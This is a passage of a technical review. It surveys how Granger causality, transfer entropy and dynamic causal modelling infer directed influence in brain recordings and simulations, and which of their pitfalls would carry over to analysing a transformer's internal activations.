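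Some recent models do not fit this account. In a standard stream, according to *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026), early features remain in the sum but later layers cannot pick them out individually. A design called Attention Residuals stores earlier outputs separately. *Depth Memory* (2026) explains that each layer's input is then a weighted average of all earlier layers' outputs, with weights that depend on those outputs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that stores only one sum for every four transformer layers. The vector entering a layer is no longer the full state of such a model, because a later layer can also read an older stored sum. Conditioning on that vector alone therefore no longer guarantees a zero score, but conditioning on everything in storage does.

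### A system without noise

Neurons are noisy, so a brain area's response to the same picture varies somewhat from one viewing to the next. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that in a trained artificial network, every node's computation is deterministic and only the input data vary. A language model may sample its next token at random, but once that token is in the text, the text fully determines the activations.

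All the probabilities in a transfer entropy score therefore come from the choice of texts. Suppose an attention head copies the name of a city. If every text in the sample is about Paris, the head carries zero bits. With two equally common cities it carries 1 bit, and with 1,024 it carries 10, even though the network is the same in all three cases. Neuroscientists also choose their stimuli, but brain activity varies even when the stimulus stays the same.

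The lack of noise also affects the size of the scores. In the earlier linear example, Y(t) = 0.5 X(t−1) + noise, Granger causality from X to Y is

ln (1 + 0.25 × variance of X ÷ variance of noise)

With both variances equal to 1, the score is 0.223. It rises to 3.26 if the noise variance falls to 0.01, and to 7.82 at 0.0001. As the noise variance approaches zero, the score grows without limit, though X's effect on Y stays the same. If the variance of X approaches zero instead, so does the score. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) describes this second case in neuroscience, where transfer entropy can miss a strong influence that is the same on every trial. If Y's own past predicts Y perfectly, both forecasts have zero error and the ratio is undefined.

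Deep-learning researchers ran into a related problem when they tried to measure how much information each layer keeps about the input. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed that in common deterministic networks this information is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones. Earlier studies had sorted activations into bins and reported that the information fell during training. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation for a set of 4,096 inputs and found that, as the bins shrank, every curve approached ln 4,096, or about 8.3 nats, the entropy of the input set. The falls came from the binning, and reflected activations for inputs of the same class clustering together rather than a loss of information. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of this work, calls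 such estimates "problematic, if not futile" for deterministic networks.

Goldfeld and colleagues' remedy was to add random noise to every hidden neuron. An image classifier made about 50 errors on the validation set both without noise and at a noise level of 0.05, but about 2,200 at a level of 0.5. Adding noise makes the information finite, but the measured amount then depends on how much noise the researcher adds.

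Language models take discrete tokens, so they are close to the constant case. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that under mild assumptions two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models, and the vectors stayed distinct across the layers of the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 models they examined.

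This undermines transfer entropy between positions, the most promising use of depth as time. A position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. If its vector identifies the whole text up to that point, that vector also determines everything the other positions could send. Exact transfer entropy into the position is therefore zero, however much information attention moves. An estimate from linear regression would still be positive, because the regression cannot decode the entire text from one vector. But the score would depend on what the regression can extract, and a more powerful estimator could make it smaller.

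The same difficulty arose earlier outside AI. In *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems*, Sugihara, May and colleagues (2012) argue that Granger causality requires separability, meaning that removing a cause from the data also removes the information about it. In a deterministic system of predators and prey, the predators' own history already contains information about the prey, so leaving out the prey may not make a forecast of the predators any worse. Granger had noticed early on that deterministic systems might be a problem for his method.

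False links can also appear. Butler and colleagues give two equations in which X affects Y but Y does not affect X. Because X can be calculated exactly from Y's last two values, they warn that a test could report influence from Y to X. A perfect forecasting method would not produce this false link, because X's own past already predicts X. But a linear regression cannot reproduce the nonlinear rule that X follows, so adding Y's past may improve its forecast. In a deterministic system, whether a test finds a link can therefore depend on how good the forecasting method is.

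### Granger causality maps

In *Granger Causality Maps for Langevin Systems*, Barnett, Wahl and colleagues (2025) offer a way to define Granger causality without noise. They start from a system's equations rather than recordings. At each state the system can reach, they replace its nonlinear behavior with the best linear approximation. They can then calculate Granger causality exactly for that approximation, per unit of time. These values form a map, and averaging them along the system's path gives an overall score.

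The method works for deterministic systems because Granger causality depends on a ratio of variances. In the linear example above, multiplying the variances of X and the noise by the same factor leaves the score unchanged. Barnett and colleagues show that the same holds for their rate, so they can shrink all the noise towards zero by a common factor without changing the map. The noise's relative size in different variables and any correlations remain, and they call this pattern a "ghost of noise".

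The paper tests the method on the Lorenz system, three equations that produce chaotic motion, with equal and independent noise in each variable. The third variable does not appear in the equation for the first, and the score from third to first was exactly zero. The other scores were generally positive. The paper proposes using the maps to study information transfer within and between the layers of transformers, and gives AI safety as one reason, but it does not analyse a transformer.

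The method is hard to apply to a transformer. Its equations describe continuous time without delays, whereas a transformer works in separate steps. For nonlinear systems, the paper leaves open whether the averaged score equals transfer entropy. The researcher must also choose a pattern of noise, because a transformer has no natural one. Every component could be given equal noise, but a different pattern would change the scores.

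The maps also rely on more than observation. For a single source variable, the rate from source to target is

(effect of a small change in the source)² × remaining uncertainty about the source ÷ noise in the target

The first factor comes from the equations and describes the effect of a small intervention, which is why the method correctly gives zero in the Lorenz system. In a transformer, anyone with the weights can calculate such effects directly, without Granger causality. The other two factors come from the assumed noise, so it is unclear what they would add. The effects of small changes also may not predict the effects of large ones, such as removing an attention head.

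### Two wirings with the same recordings

A minimal example shows what recordings of a deterministic network leave open. Let m be a fair bit in the input, such as whether the text names Paris or Rome. Component A copies m. A later component B also ends up equal to m, and there are two ways this could happen:

Wiring 1: B reads A

Wiring 2: B reads m directly from the input

In both cases all three values are 0 in half the runs and 1 in the other half. A and B share 1 bit, but if we condition on the input they share 0 bits, because m already fixes both. No calculation on the recordings could distinguish the two wirings, however many runs we record. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) uses a similar example to argue against conditional mutual information as a measure of causal strength. The measure is zero whenever the source is a copy of the variable we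 condition on, even if the source has a strong effect.

We can tell the two wirings apart with one intervention. If we set A to 0 in every run, B is always 0 under wiring 1 but still follows m under wiring 2.

| | Wiring 1 | Wiring 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Information shared by A and B | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The same, given the input | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| B after setting A to 0 | always 0 | equal to m |

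Noise inside the system would have helped distinguish the two wirings. If A sometimes miscopied m at random, B would repeat A's mistakes under wiring 1 but not under wiring 2. Random errors in a brain area can act as small natural experiments if the recording captures them. A transformer makes no random errors. It may miscopy m when some other word is present, but B might also be responding to that word, so either wiring could still explain B's behavior.

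### Which pitfalls carry over

Access to the network removes several problems that neuroscientists have long faced. Software can record every activation exactly, which meets the condition for Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover's guarantee that an unbroken path leads from a specified message to any output that depends on it. Specifying a message also keeps the scores finite, since a component cannot carry more than 1 bit about a one-bit message. But the guarantee does not identify which of several copies of the message the network uses, so it cannot distinguish the two wirings either.

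Even with perfect recordings, the number of possible links is a problem. In the modest model with 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers, a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would produce about 25,000 false links if no real ones existed. Stricter thresholds reduce that number but also exclude weak real links. Researchers can simplify the analysis by representing each head with a single number, such as the size of its output, but two outputs of the same size can carry information about entirely different words.

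| Pitfall | In brain recordings | In a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| **Vanishes** | | |
| Sensor noise | Instruments add errors to the signal | Software reads activations exactly |
| Blood-flow delay | fMRI signals lag behind neural activity, by different amounts in different areas | No blood signal stands between activity and recording |
| Slow sampling | Influence can pass between two samples | Vanishes across depth, but tokens as time bring it back |
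| Unrecorded nodes | Most neurons go unrecorded | Vanishes if the researcher records every component |
| **Persists** | | |
| Common driver | A third area can drive two others | The text drives nearly every component |
| Redundancy | Several areas can carry the same signal | Several heads can carry the same word |
| Synergy | Pairwise scores can miss joint effects | Pairwise scores can miss joint effects |
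| Choice of nodes | Results depend on how researchers divide the brain | Results depend on the choice of heads, MLP blocks, positions or features |
| Many comparisons | 100 areas give 9,900 directed pairs | A modest model has half a million pairs of heads |
| **New** | | |
| No past of its own | An area persists over time | A head acts once per token, and its earlier outputs do not feed back into it on a fixed text |
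| Full conditioning | Can remove indirect links and keep direct ones | Conditioning on the whole residual stream removes every link between layers |
| No internal noise | Random variation can help to separate two wirings | Scores can be zero, infinite or undefined, and depend on the estimator |
| All variation comes from the input | Stimuli and internal noise both vary | A different set of texts can change every score |

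## Simulations with known wiring

Simulations provide the ground truth that brain recordings lack. The researcher chooses which nodes influence which, generates activity from that wiring, runs an inference method on the activity alone, and compares the inferred map with the true wiring. The researcher can also add one flaw at a time, such as sensor noise or slow sampling, and count the errors it causes.

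### Finding links and finding directions

*Network modelling methods for FMRI* (2011), by an imaging group at Oxford, is a much-cited comparison of connectivity methods for fMRI. Neuroscientists were already using many such methods on brain scans, but almost none had been carefully tested. The group built 28 simulations that varied the network, the experiment and the flaws in the data. The data are available on the FMRIB Analysis Group's *NetSim* page, which refers to 50 simulated subjects. *A Functional Data Method for Causal Dynamic Network Modeling of Task-Related fMRI* describes one of the simulations, in which the network had 50 brain areas in ten groups of five.

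Several methods were good at finding links, but direction was harder to recover. One of these methods was partial correlation, which measures how closely two areas vary together after allowing for all the other areas. It is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which area influences the other. The Oxford group had reasonable success in recovering direction with Patel's τ, which compares how often each area is active when the other is.

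Methods that rely on time lags, including Granger causality, performed very poorly. According to *The resting-state causal human connectome is characterized by hub connectivity*, several versions of Granger causality had negligible accuracy in these simulations at identifying links or their directions. Two newer versions, which other researchers tested later, also had low precision when the noise was realistic.

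The fMRI signal is part of the reason. *Increasing robustness of pairwise methods for effective connectivity in magnetic resonance imaging* notes that scanners typically take less than one sample per second, and that the blood response follows neural firing by 3 to 6 seconds. The delay also differs between areas. If area A drives area B within 0.02 seconds, but the blood response takes 5 seconds in A and 4 in B, B's signal changes 0.98 seconds before A's. A method that relies on lags then gets the direction backwards.

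In the Oxford simulations, the most damaging flaw was a poor choice of nodes, where the researcher's boundaries did not match the areas that worked as units. Treating a transformer's attention head as one node could cause a similar problem if the head does several unrelated jobs, or if several heads share one job.

Smith, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying effective connectivity parameters in simulated fMRI*, objected to the design of the benchmark. The Oxford group had used the equations of dynamic causal modelling to generate data from chosen connections. Smith and colleagues argued that a method will trivially fail if the simulated data do not contain the kind of interaction it is designed to detect. They derived one equation that suited three methods, including the multivariate regressions behind Granger causality, and generated new data from it. All three methods then identified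 connections better than chance.

Rankings can also depend on what is being scored. On the 50-area data, *A Functional Data Method* scored how well methods recovered the whole set of connections, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. Patel's τ, which had done well on direction, scored 0.55, while the paper's own method scored 0.95.

### Detecting changes in influence

Wen, Rangarajan and Ding (2013), in *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?*, obtained a more favourable result with a narrower test. They tested whether Granger causality in the scan rises when Granger causality between the neurons rises. That is all neuroscientists need when they compare two conditions, as they often do, such as attending to a picture and ignoring it.

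Wen and colleagues simulated 3,000-second recordings of two areas, X and Y, whose activity followed a linear rule with added noise. They blurred the activity with a standard blood response, kept one sample every 2 seconds and added measurement noise. In each of 100 experiments, they varied the strength of the influence and checked whether the scores from the neural activity and from the scan rose together. They counted a match between scores for the same direction of influence as correct and a match between scores for opposite directions as a false positive.

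| Simulated case | Correct matches | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| X influences Y only | 95% | 1% |
| X and Y influence each other | 50% | 0.5% |
| Both directions, with unequal blood delays | 27.5% | 8% |
| The same, after correcting for the delays | 37% | 2% |

The method therefore missed many real changes but rarely assigned one to the wrong direction, unless blood delays differed. Correcting for the delays requires knowing their size. *Directed functional connectivity using dynamic graphical models* notes that researchers usually don't know this for real data.

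Wen and colleagues also kept the amount of noise in the neural activity fixed, so a higher score could only come from stronger influence. A real experimental condition could also change the noise, which alters the score even when X's effect on Y stays the same, as in the earlier linear example. Comparing one pair of heads on two sets of texts has a similar weakness, because the texts determine how much each head's output varies.

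### One regression or two

*A study of problems encountered in Granger causality analysis from a neuroscience perspective* (Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon, 2017) criticised the method with two simulations. One had three nodes with rhythms of 40, 10 and 50 cycles per second. Node 1 drove node 2, which drove node 3. Stokes and Purdon calculated Granger causality separately for each frequency, as is common in studies of brain rhythms.

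The usual procedure fits one regression with the source's past and another without it. In this system, three past values of every node are enough for the full regression. The regression without the source can capture the source's influence only through the histories of the remaining nodes, and in general no finite number of past values is enough. Using only a few gives a poor fit and a biased score, but using many requires estimating more coefficients from the same data, which makes the score vary widely from one recording to the next.

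In *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017) generated the data 100 times and confirmed both problems, finding strong bias with three past values and very large variability with 20. They then used a state-space estimator, which fits only the full model and calculates from it how well the smaller set of nodes would predict itself. Its scores closely followed the true values for the two real links and were negligible from node 3 to node 1, where there was no link.

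Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, found the same improvement in 10,000 simulated recordings of 500 time points each. Some error remained, partly because this method's estimates cannot be negative, so random errors raise the average when the true value is zero. Barnett and colleagues also pointed out that the problem had been known since 2006 and that several published methods already solved it.

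Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, accepted that a single fit avoids these errors and regretted missing earlier papers on the state-space method. They argued that their warning was still useful because many analysts continued to fit two regressions.

The problem could also occur in a transformer if a researcher treats tokens as time steps and leaves out some heads. Treating layers as time steps mostly avoids it, because both regressions can include every earlier layer if there are enough texts to estimate the coefficients.

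### The receiver's dynamics

Stokes and Purdon's other simulation had two nodes, with node 1 driving node 2. They kept node 1's rhythm at 50 cycles per second and set node 2's own rhythm to 10, 30 or 50. Granger causality from node 1 to node 2 was identical in all three cases, at every frequency.

A small change to the earlier linear example shows why. Let Y keep part of its previous value:

Y(t) = a Y(t−1) + 0.5 X(t−1) + noise

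X and the noise are again fresh draws with variance 1. Y's past is known, so a Y(t−1) can be subtracted whatever the value of a. The remainder has variance 1.25 without X's past and 1 with it, so the Granger score is always ln 1.25 = 0.223. But the total effect of X on Y depends on a. If a is 0, one extra unit of X raises Y by 0.5 for a single step. If a is 0.9, it raises Y by 0.5, then 0.45, then 0.405, and so on, for a total of 5, which is ten times as large.

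Stokes and Purdon consider this a serious flaw because neuroscientists usually want to explain an observed effect, such as a rhythm in the receiving area. A measure that doesn't account for the receiver's dynamics leaves out part of the explanation.

Faes and colleagues call the property "absolutely reasonable". They use a related measure, directed coherence, which gives the share of the receiver's power at each frequency that comes from the transmitter. Multiplying this share by the receiver's total power at that frequency gives the amount of power that comes from the transmitter. In the simulation, this amount changed with the receiver's rhythm, but the share did not.

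Barnett and colleagues argue that Granger causality measures directed information flow, and that researchers who want to identify the mechanism should use a method such as dynamic causal modelling. Stokes and Purdon accept the distinction but expect that, in practice, researchers will interpret information flow as mechanism.

A better estimator therefore removes the bias and variance of the two-regression method, but it cannot make Granger causality sensitive to the receiver's dynamics, because even the exact score does not depend on them. Barnett and colleagues are right that this does not make the score wrong as a measure of prediction, but it does limit the score's use to an overseer. Later layers of a transformer can amplify or cancel what a component writes into the residual stream, and an overseer needs to know how much of that output affects the answer.

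Barnett and colleagues list other remaining problems, including nonlinear systems, rules that change over time and influences from outside the system. *VARX Granger Analysis* (2024) gives known outside inputs their own terms in the regression, which separates their delayed effects from the effects of the nodes on each other. In a transformer, the text is the outside input, but it determines every activation, so a regression that captured all of its effects would leave no variation to attribute to the components.

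### Slow dynamics, noise and sampling

Friston, Bastos and colleagues (2014), in *Granger causality revisited*, tested whether Granger causality would show a backward connection that did not exist. They simulated two brain sources, each with four populations of neurons, with a connection only from the first source to the second. When measurement noise was low and disturbances died away quickly, the method correctly found the forward influence, mainly in the fast gamma range, and no backward influence.

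Friston and colleagues then raised the gain, which controls how strongly each population responds to input. This made disturbances inside the sources last longer. Their regression used 16 past values at 256 samples per second, so it covered one sixteenth of a second. When disturbances lasted longer than that, the regression could not represent them properly, and a strong false backward influence appeared in the gamma range. Adding more past values would not be practical, because a system close to instability needs a nearly infinite number.

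A nonparametric estimator solved this problem. It uses the signals' frequency spectra instead of a fixed number of past values, and it correctly detected no backward influence.

As measurement noise increased, both estimators gave lower forward scores and false backward scores. False backward scores can appear when, for example, X changes slowly and drives Y, and the sensor on X is noisy while the sensor on Y is accurate. X's recorded past then gives only a rough idea of its true state. Y's past also contains information about that state because X drives Y, so adding it improves the prediction of X. The Granger score from Y to X is therefore positive even though Y has no effect on X.

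According to Friston and colleagues, the noise levels that caused problems were higher than those in typical electrode recordings. As a remedy, they proposed fitting a dynamic causal model, which represents measurement noise separately from neural activity, and calculating Granger causality from that model.

A researcher studying a transformer can introduce a similar error by recording only the size of a head's output. If the head influences several other components, conditioning on its output size removes only part of that shared influence, so false links between those components can remain.

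The sampling interval can also hide real links or create false ones. In *Analysis of sampling artifacts on the Granger causality analysis for topology extraction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2014) simulated two neurons, one of which drove the other. When they sampled every 0.5 milliseconds, the Granger causality score was 0.00083 in the true direction and 0.00001 in the other. As they lengthened the interval, the score in the true direction repeatedly fell almost to zero and rose again. At other intervals, the score can be positive where there is no influence.

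Sampling as fast as possible does not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues showed that as the sampling interval approaches zero, the score shrinks in proportion to it, because each step adds very little new information. A transformer computes in separate layers, so it has a natural smallest step. But recording only every fourth layer to save memory brings back the risk that influence passes between samples.

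### Strongly recurrent networks

The problems above come from poor data, an unsuitable estimator or a measure suited to a different question. Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete identified a problem that remains even when researchers record every neuron. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) states that inferred connectivity is systematically biased in strongly recurrent networks, where neurons influence one another through loops, however much data there is.

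Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) explains the cause. Strong recurrence makes the activity of many neurons highly correlated, including neurons with no direct connection. An inference method has to attribute these correlations to the real connections. If the method's statistical model differs from the process that generated the data, it does this only partially and infers connections that do not exist. The lab considers such a mismatch inevitable in real systems.

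A small example, not from their paper, shows how a wrong model can produce a false link even with unlimited data. Let A and N be independent fair bits, and let B equal 2A + N. C depends only on B, and equals 1 when B is 3 and 0 otherwise.

| A | N | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A has no direct connection to C, and B determines C exactly. But a linear regression cannot represent the jump at 3, so predicting C from B alone leaves an error variance of 0.075. Adding A reduces this to 0.0625, because A partly corrects for the regression's wrong shape. The Granger score from A to C, given B, is therefore ln(0.075 ÷ 0.0625) = 0.18. More data would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to zero.

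Das and Fiete suggest briefly suppressing the network with a simple input and recording its activity while it is far from its usual equilibrium. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits are affected by systematic errors* (2020), simple analyses of such recordings can work better than sophisticated inference from equilibrium data. This requires disturbing the network, so the method is no longer purely observational.

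Das and Fiete's result for strongly recurrent networks does not apply directly to a transformer's single pass over a fixed text, which has no loops and no equilibrium for activity to settle into. But the cause they identify, fitting the wrong model to correlated variables, can occur without recurrence, as in the example with A, B and C. A transformer's components are also correlated, and its attention heads and MLP blocks are nonlinear. The same kind of bias is therefore possible in a single pass, though its size there is unknown.

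Generating text creates a loop, but a narrower one than those in the brain, because only the chosen token returns to the network's input at each step. Activations recorded over a long generated answer still resemble the case Das and Fiete studied more closely than activations from a single pass do.

To remove this feedback from the data, the researcher would need texts that the model did not write. Running the finished answer through the model again as a fixed text would produce the same activations, with the same correlations, because the text still reflects the model's earlier choices.

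### How far the simulator resembles the real system

Simulations can show that a method fails under specified conditions. A good score is harder to generalise, because it also depends on how the researcher generated the data. Wen and colleagues simulated neural activity with the same kind of linear regression that Granger causality fits. Friston and colleagues used a neural model from the dynamic causal modelling software, then recommended dynamic causal modelling as the remedy for noise. Both choices were reasonable, but each gave one method data that suited its assumptions.

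Simulations cannot establish which set of assumptions is closer to the brain. Choosing a fair comparison can also be difficult. *Directed functional connectivity using dynamic graphical models* reports that its simulated data were incompatible with a recent version of dynamic causal modelling, because that version assumes spontaneous neural fluctuations and the data had none.

Simulations can also omit features of real circuits that make inference harder. Srinivasan and Stevens (2011), in *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, discuss work by Kispersky and colleagues, who found that the mechanisms that keep a neural circuit working when its properties change also make Granger causality fail. A simulated network whose links the researcher chose may lack these mechanisms, so a method's success on it would not show that the method works when they are present.

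Researchers can record a transformer directly, so they don't need to simulate one, but the recordings don't show which routes information took. A detection rate from simulated brain signals can't show how reliably a method would find those routes, because the rate would apply to a transformer only if its components produced the same kinds of signals and dependencies as the simulator.

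## Dynamic causal modelling and the dispute over it

Dynamic causal modelling (DCM) includes blood-flow delays and sensor noise in the model it fits, instead of leaving them as sources of error. Zeidman, Jafarian and colleagues (2019), in *A guide to group effective connectivity analysis, part 1*, call it the predominant method for inferring effective connectivity from brain imaging. DCM has drawn sharp criticism, largely because its results depend on which hypotheses the researcher chooses to compare.

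### From hidden activity to a recorded signal

*Dynamic causal modelling* (2003) introduced the method with three sets of parameters, which appear in one equation:

dx/dt = (A + u₁B₁ + u₂B₂ + …) x + C u

Here x lists the hidden activity of each brain area, and dx/dt is how fast that activity is changing. The list u records the experimental conditions, usually with 1 for present and 0 for absent. A holds the couplings between areas that apply regardless of condition. Each B gives how much one condition changes those couplings, and C gives how strongly each condition drives each area directly.

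Suppose a person watches dots on a screen and sometimes pays close attention to them. Let x₁ be activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and x₂ activity in V5, which responds to motion. With invented numbers, the model might be

dx₁/dt = −0.5 x₁ + u₁

dx₂/dt = (0.2 + 0.3 u₂) x₁ − 0.5 x₂

where u₁ is 1 when the dots are visible and u₂ is 1 when the person attends to them. The −0.5 terms make activity die away. With the dots on, V1 settles at 2, where the decay of 0.5 × 2 balances the input of 1. V5 settles at 0.8 without attention and at 2 with it. V1 is equally active in both cases, so this model attributes the change in V5 to a stronger connection from V1.

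Because the equation describes continuous time, it avoids an error that can arise in regressions on sampled data. *Dynamic causal modeling and Granger causality* (Friston, 2011) gives an example with three areas, in which area 2 influences area 3 and area 3 influences area 1, but area 2 has no direct connection to area 1. Some of area 2's influence reaches area 1 through area 3 between one sample and the next. A regression that includes all three areas therefore has a coefficient of −0.044 from area 2 to area 1, although the corresponding coupling in A is zero.

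For fMRI, a second set of equations converts hidden neural activity into the scanner's signal. Neural activity triggers a chemical signal that increases blood flow, the veins swell, and the amount of oxygen-poor blood in them changes. The standard model describes these steps with four differential equations and gives each area its own blood-flow parameters. In the model, a late signal can therefore come from a slow blood-flow response rather than late neural activity.

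Friston argues that the exact form of the blood-flow model hardly matters for the couplings if the model is flexible enough. Daniel Handwerker disagrees in *A discussion of causal inference on fMRI data* (Poldrack, 2013), a blog post that collects a debate among neuroscientists. Handwerker had found that a modest, realistic difference in the dip after the peak of the blood response could reverse the direction of influence that DCM inferred.

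### Fitting a model and scoring it

Before fitting, the researcher gives each parameter a prior, a probability distribution over its plausible values. The hypothesis sets many couplings to exactly zero. In *An MCMC-Based Method for Dynamic Causal Modeling of Effective Connectivity*, Fales, Song and Lazar (2026) give the remaining couplings between areas priors centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. They hold each area's coupling to itself close to −0.5 so that activity cannot grow without limit.

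Combining the priors with the data gives the posterior, the distribution of parameter values after seeing the recordings. Nobody can calculate it exactly for the standard model. SPM, the most widely used software, therefore approximates it with a Gaussian and adjusts that Gaussian to maximise a quantity called the free energy:

free energy = log evidence − divergence between the Gaussian and the true posterior

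The divergence is never negative, so raising the free energy brings it closer to the log evidence and improves the approximation. But the search can stop at a local maximum. Fales and colleagues also note that such methods often understate uncertainty, particularly when the true posterior is not Gaussian.

A model's evidence averages the probability of the data over the prior:

p(data | model) = ∫ p(data | θ, model) p(θ | model) dθ

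where θ stands for all the parameters. *Comparing hemodynamic models with DCM* explains why fit alone is a poor guide: it keeps improving as a model becomes more complex, and eventually the extra parameters fit noise.

An example with a single coupling shows how the averaging penalises complexity. Suppose the data measure the coupling with a standard error of 0.1. One model fixes the coupling at zero, and the other gives it a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the measured value is 0.1, the model with the coupling fits better, but the evidence favours the model without it by about 6 to 1, because the wider prior puts most of its probability on values that the data rule out. If the measured value is 0.3, the evidence favours including the coupling by about 9 to 1. With a prior ten times as wide, the evidence at 0.3 would slightly favour leaving the coupling out.

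Researchers usually report the difference in log evidence between two models. A difference of 3 means odds of e³, or about 20 to 1, in favour of the model with more evidence, if both were equally likely at the start. In simulations, *Comparing Dynamic Causal Models using AIC, BIC and Free Energy* (Penny, 2012) found that free energy was better for choosing between models than two simpler scores, AIC and BIC. All such scores are relative, however. *Dynamic causal modelling revisited* states that there is no true model, and that a researcher can infer only that one model is better than another.

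### The critique by Lohmann and colleagues

In 2012 Gabriele Lohmann and three co-authors published a critique of dynamic causal modelling (DCM) that questioned the number of possible models and how researchers choose between them and validate the chosen model. After others replied, Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues wrote in *Response to commentaries on our paper* (2013) that a debate about DCM's validity was long overdue.

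The number of possible models grows very quickly with the number of brain areas. Five areas have 20 possible directed connections, and each can be present or absent, which gives 2²⁰ or 1,048,576 wirings. If one experimental condition may also change any connection that is present, each connection has three options, for a total of 3²⁰ or about 3.5 billion models. Researchers have often compared only a small selection, so the best model they found may be far worse than one they didn't test. *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI*, which studied people with and without Parkinson's disease, compared 48.

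As Tal Yarkoni describes the critique in Poldrack's post, Lohmann and colleagues showed that DCM's selection procedure could not reliably distinguish families of plausible models from wildly implausible ones. Yarkoni doubts that a method with this problem could make the harder choice between two plausible models.

The winning model may also fit the data badly. Poldrack had given up on DCM because the models generally fitted very poorly, though the experiments used rapidly changing stimuli, which suit DCM less well. Micah Allen, who defends the method in the same discussion, reports models that explained only 6 to 12 per cent of the variation in one fMRI experiment. Allen says models usually explain 20 to 60 per cent when the fMRI design suits DCM.

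### The replies

Friston, Daunizeau and Stephan (2013), in *Model selection and gobbledygook*, answered that poor fit does not by itself count against a model. In a passage that Allen quotes, they imagine fitting a model to pure measurement noise. A good model should show no signal in that data, and will have higher model evidence than one that closely fits the random fluctuations.

The argument is correct, but it does not remove the objection. A model can beat its rivals and still explain only 0.1 per cent of the real signal in a recording. Poldrack calls the argument "mathematically correct but scientifically wrongheaded".

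Allen recalls Friston and colleagues responding to the concern that implausible models can win by saying that the critique had treated all models as equally likely at the start. A researcher who considers a model implausible should give it a lower prior probability, which the evidence would then have to overcome. This is legitimate Bayesian reasoning, but it can hide a flaw shared by all the models. An implausible model may win because every candidate lacks something important, such as a common driver, and it happens to compensate best. Lowering its prior probability would promote a more plausible-looking model with the same omission.

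Friston had already rejected the idea that leaving out areas makes DCM misleading. Effective connectivity can pass through other areas, so if A influences B through an omitted area, it is still right to infer that A influences B. That defence works when the omitted area lies between A and B, but not when it drives both.

Model comparison cannot settle which areas to include in an fMRI study. Friston explains that changing the areas also changes the data, and model evidence can only rank models of the same data. Yarkoni points out that the choice is partly arbitrary, because researchers usually pick areas whose response passes a statistical threshold. So doubling the number of participants might turn a six-area model into one with fifteen. Studies that record electrical or magnetic signals outside the head can compare models with different areas, because every model has to explain data from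 the same sensors.

Some evidence suggests that the results are repeatable. In the Parkinson's study, model selection chose the same model when a group of participants returned on a second day, and in healthy people it was more consistent than the estimated coupling strengths. Repeatability rules out some kinds of chance error, but a brain area omitted from the model would distort the results in the same way on both days. Several people in Poldrack's discussion therefore asked for outside checks, such as predictions of new data, and defenders of the method pointed to a test in epileptic rats.

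### Searching large sets of models

Methods that could search many more models appeared from about 2011. In *Post hoc Bayesian model selection*, Friston and Penny (2011) fit only the full model, which contains every connection under consideration. They then calculate the evidence for each smaller model from the full model's prior and posterior.

For a single coupling, the odds in favour of removing it equal the posterior density at zero divided by the prior density at zero. In the example with a measured value of 0.1, these densities are 2.44 and 0.40, giving odds of 6.1, which matches the result of fitting both models separately. In *Network discovery with DCM*, Friston, Li and colleagues (2011) used Bayesian model selection to search for the set of absent connections that best explains the data. In *Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models*, Rosa, Friston and Penny (2012) report that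 fitting a single model allows a relatively quick search of a potentially huge set of models.

A larger set of models also creates a problem, because probability spreads across many similar models. Suppose one of the 1,048,576 possible wirings of five areas leads all the others by a log-evidence difference of 3, and the others are tied. It is 20 times as probable as any single rival, but its probability is only 0.002 per cent. It would need a lead of about 16.8 to reach 95 per cent.

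Penny, Stephan and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Families of Dynamic Causal Models*, had proposed handling this by grouping the models according to the feature of interest, such as whether area 1 influences area 2, and comparing the total evidence for each group. The answer then no longer depends on a single winning model, but it still depends on what all the models have in common. For example, if they are all smaller versions of one full model, none can contain an area that the full model lacks.

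*Characterizing Network Search Algorithms Developed for Dynamic Causal Modeling* reported that little is known about the best strategy for searching among models. It fitted all 65,536 models in one set ten times to give developers of search methods a benchmark. *There's no such thing as a 'true' model* found that the best-scoring model can be more complex than the one that generated the data, so even simulations with known wiring need careful interpretation.

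Most DCMs remain small. *Task load modulates network interactions between bilateral fronto-parietal and cerebellar areas* reports that they usually include four to six areas, because of computing demands and the difficulty of estimating many parameters from limited data. *The onco-functional reorganization of language network underlying metaplasticity induced by gliomas* fitted a larger model, with 24 areas and 576 couplings, by modelling the signals' frequency spectra.

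### When data can determine the parameters

Comparing models assumes that their parameters mean something. If two different sets of values produce exactly the same signal, even perfect data cannot show which is right. Statisticians call such parameters unidentifiable. *Differential Dynamic Causal Nets* (2026) found this problem in the Jansen–Rit model, a set of equations for a patch of cortex. One of its parameters can change without affecting the output if the others change to compensate, so no recording of the output can determine them all. The paper fixed this by rewriting the equations without that parameter.

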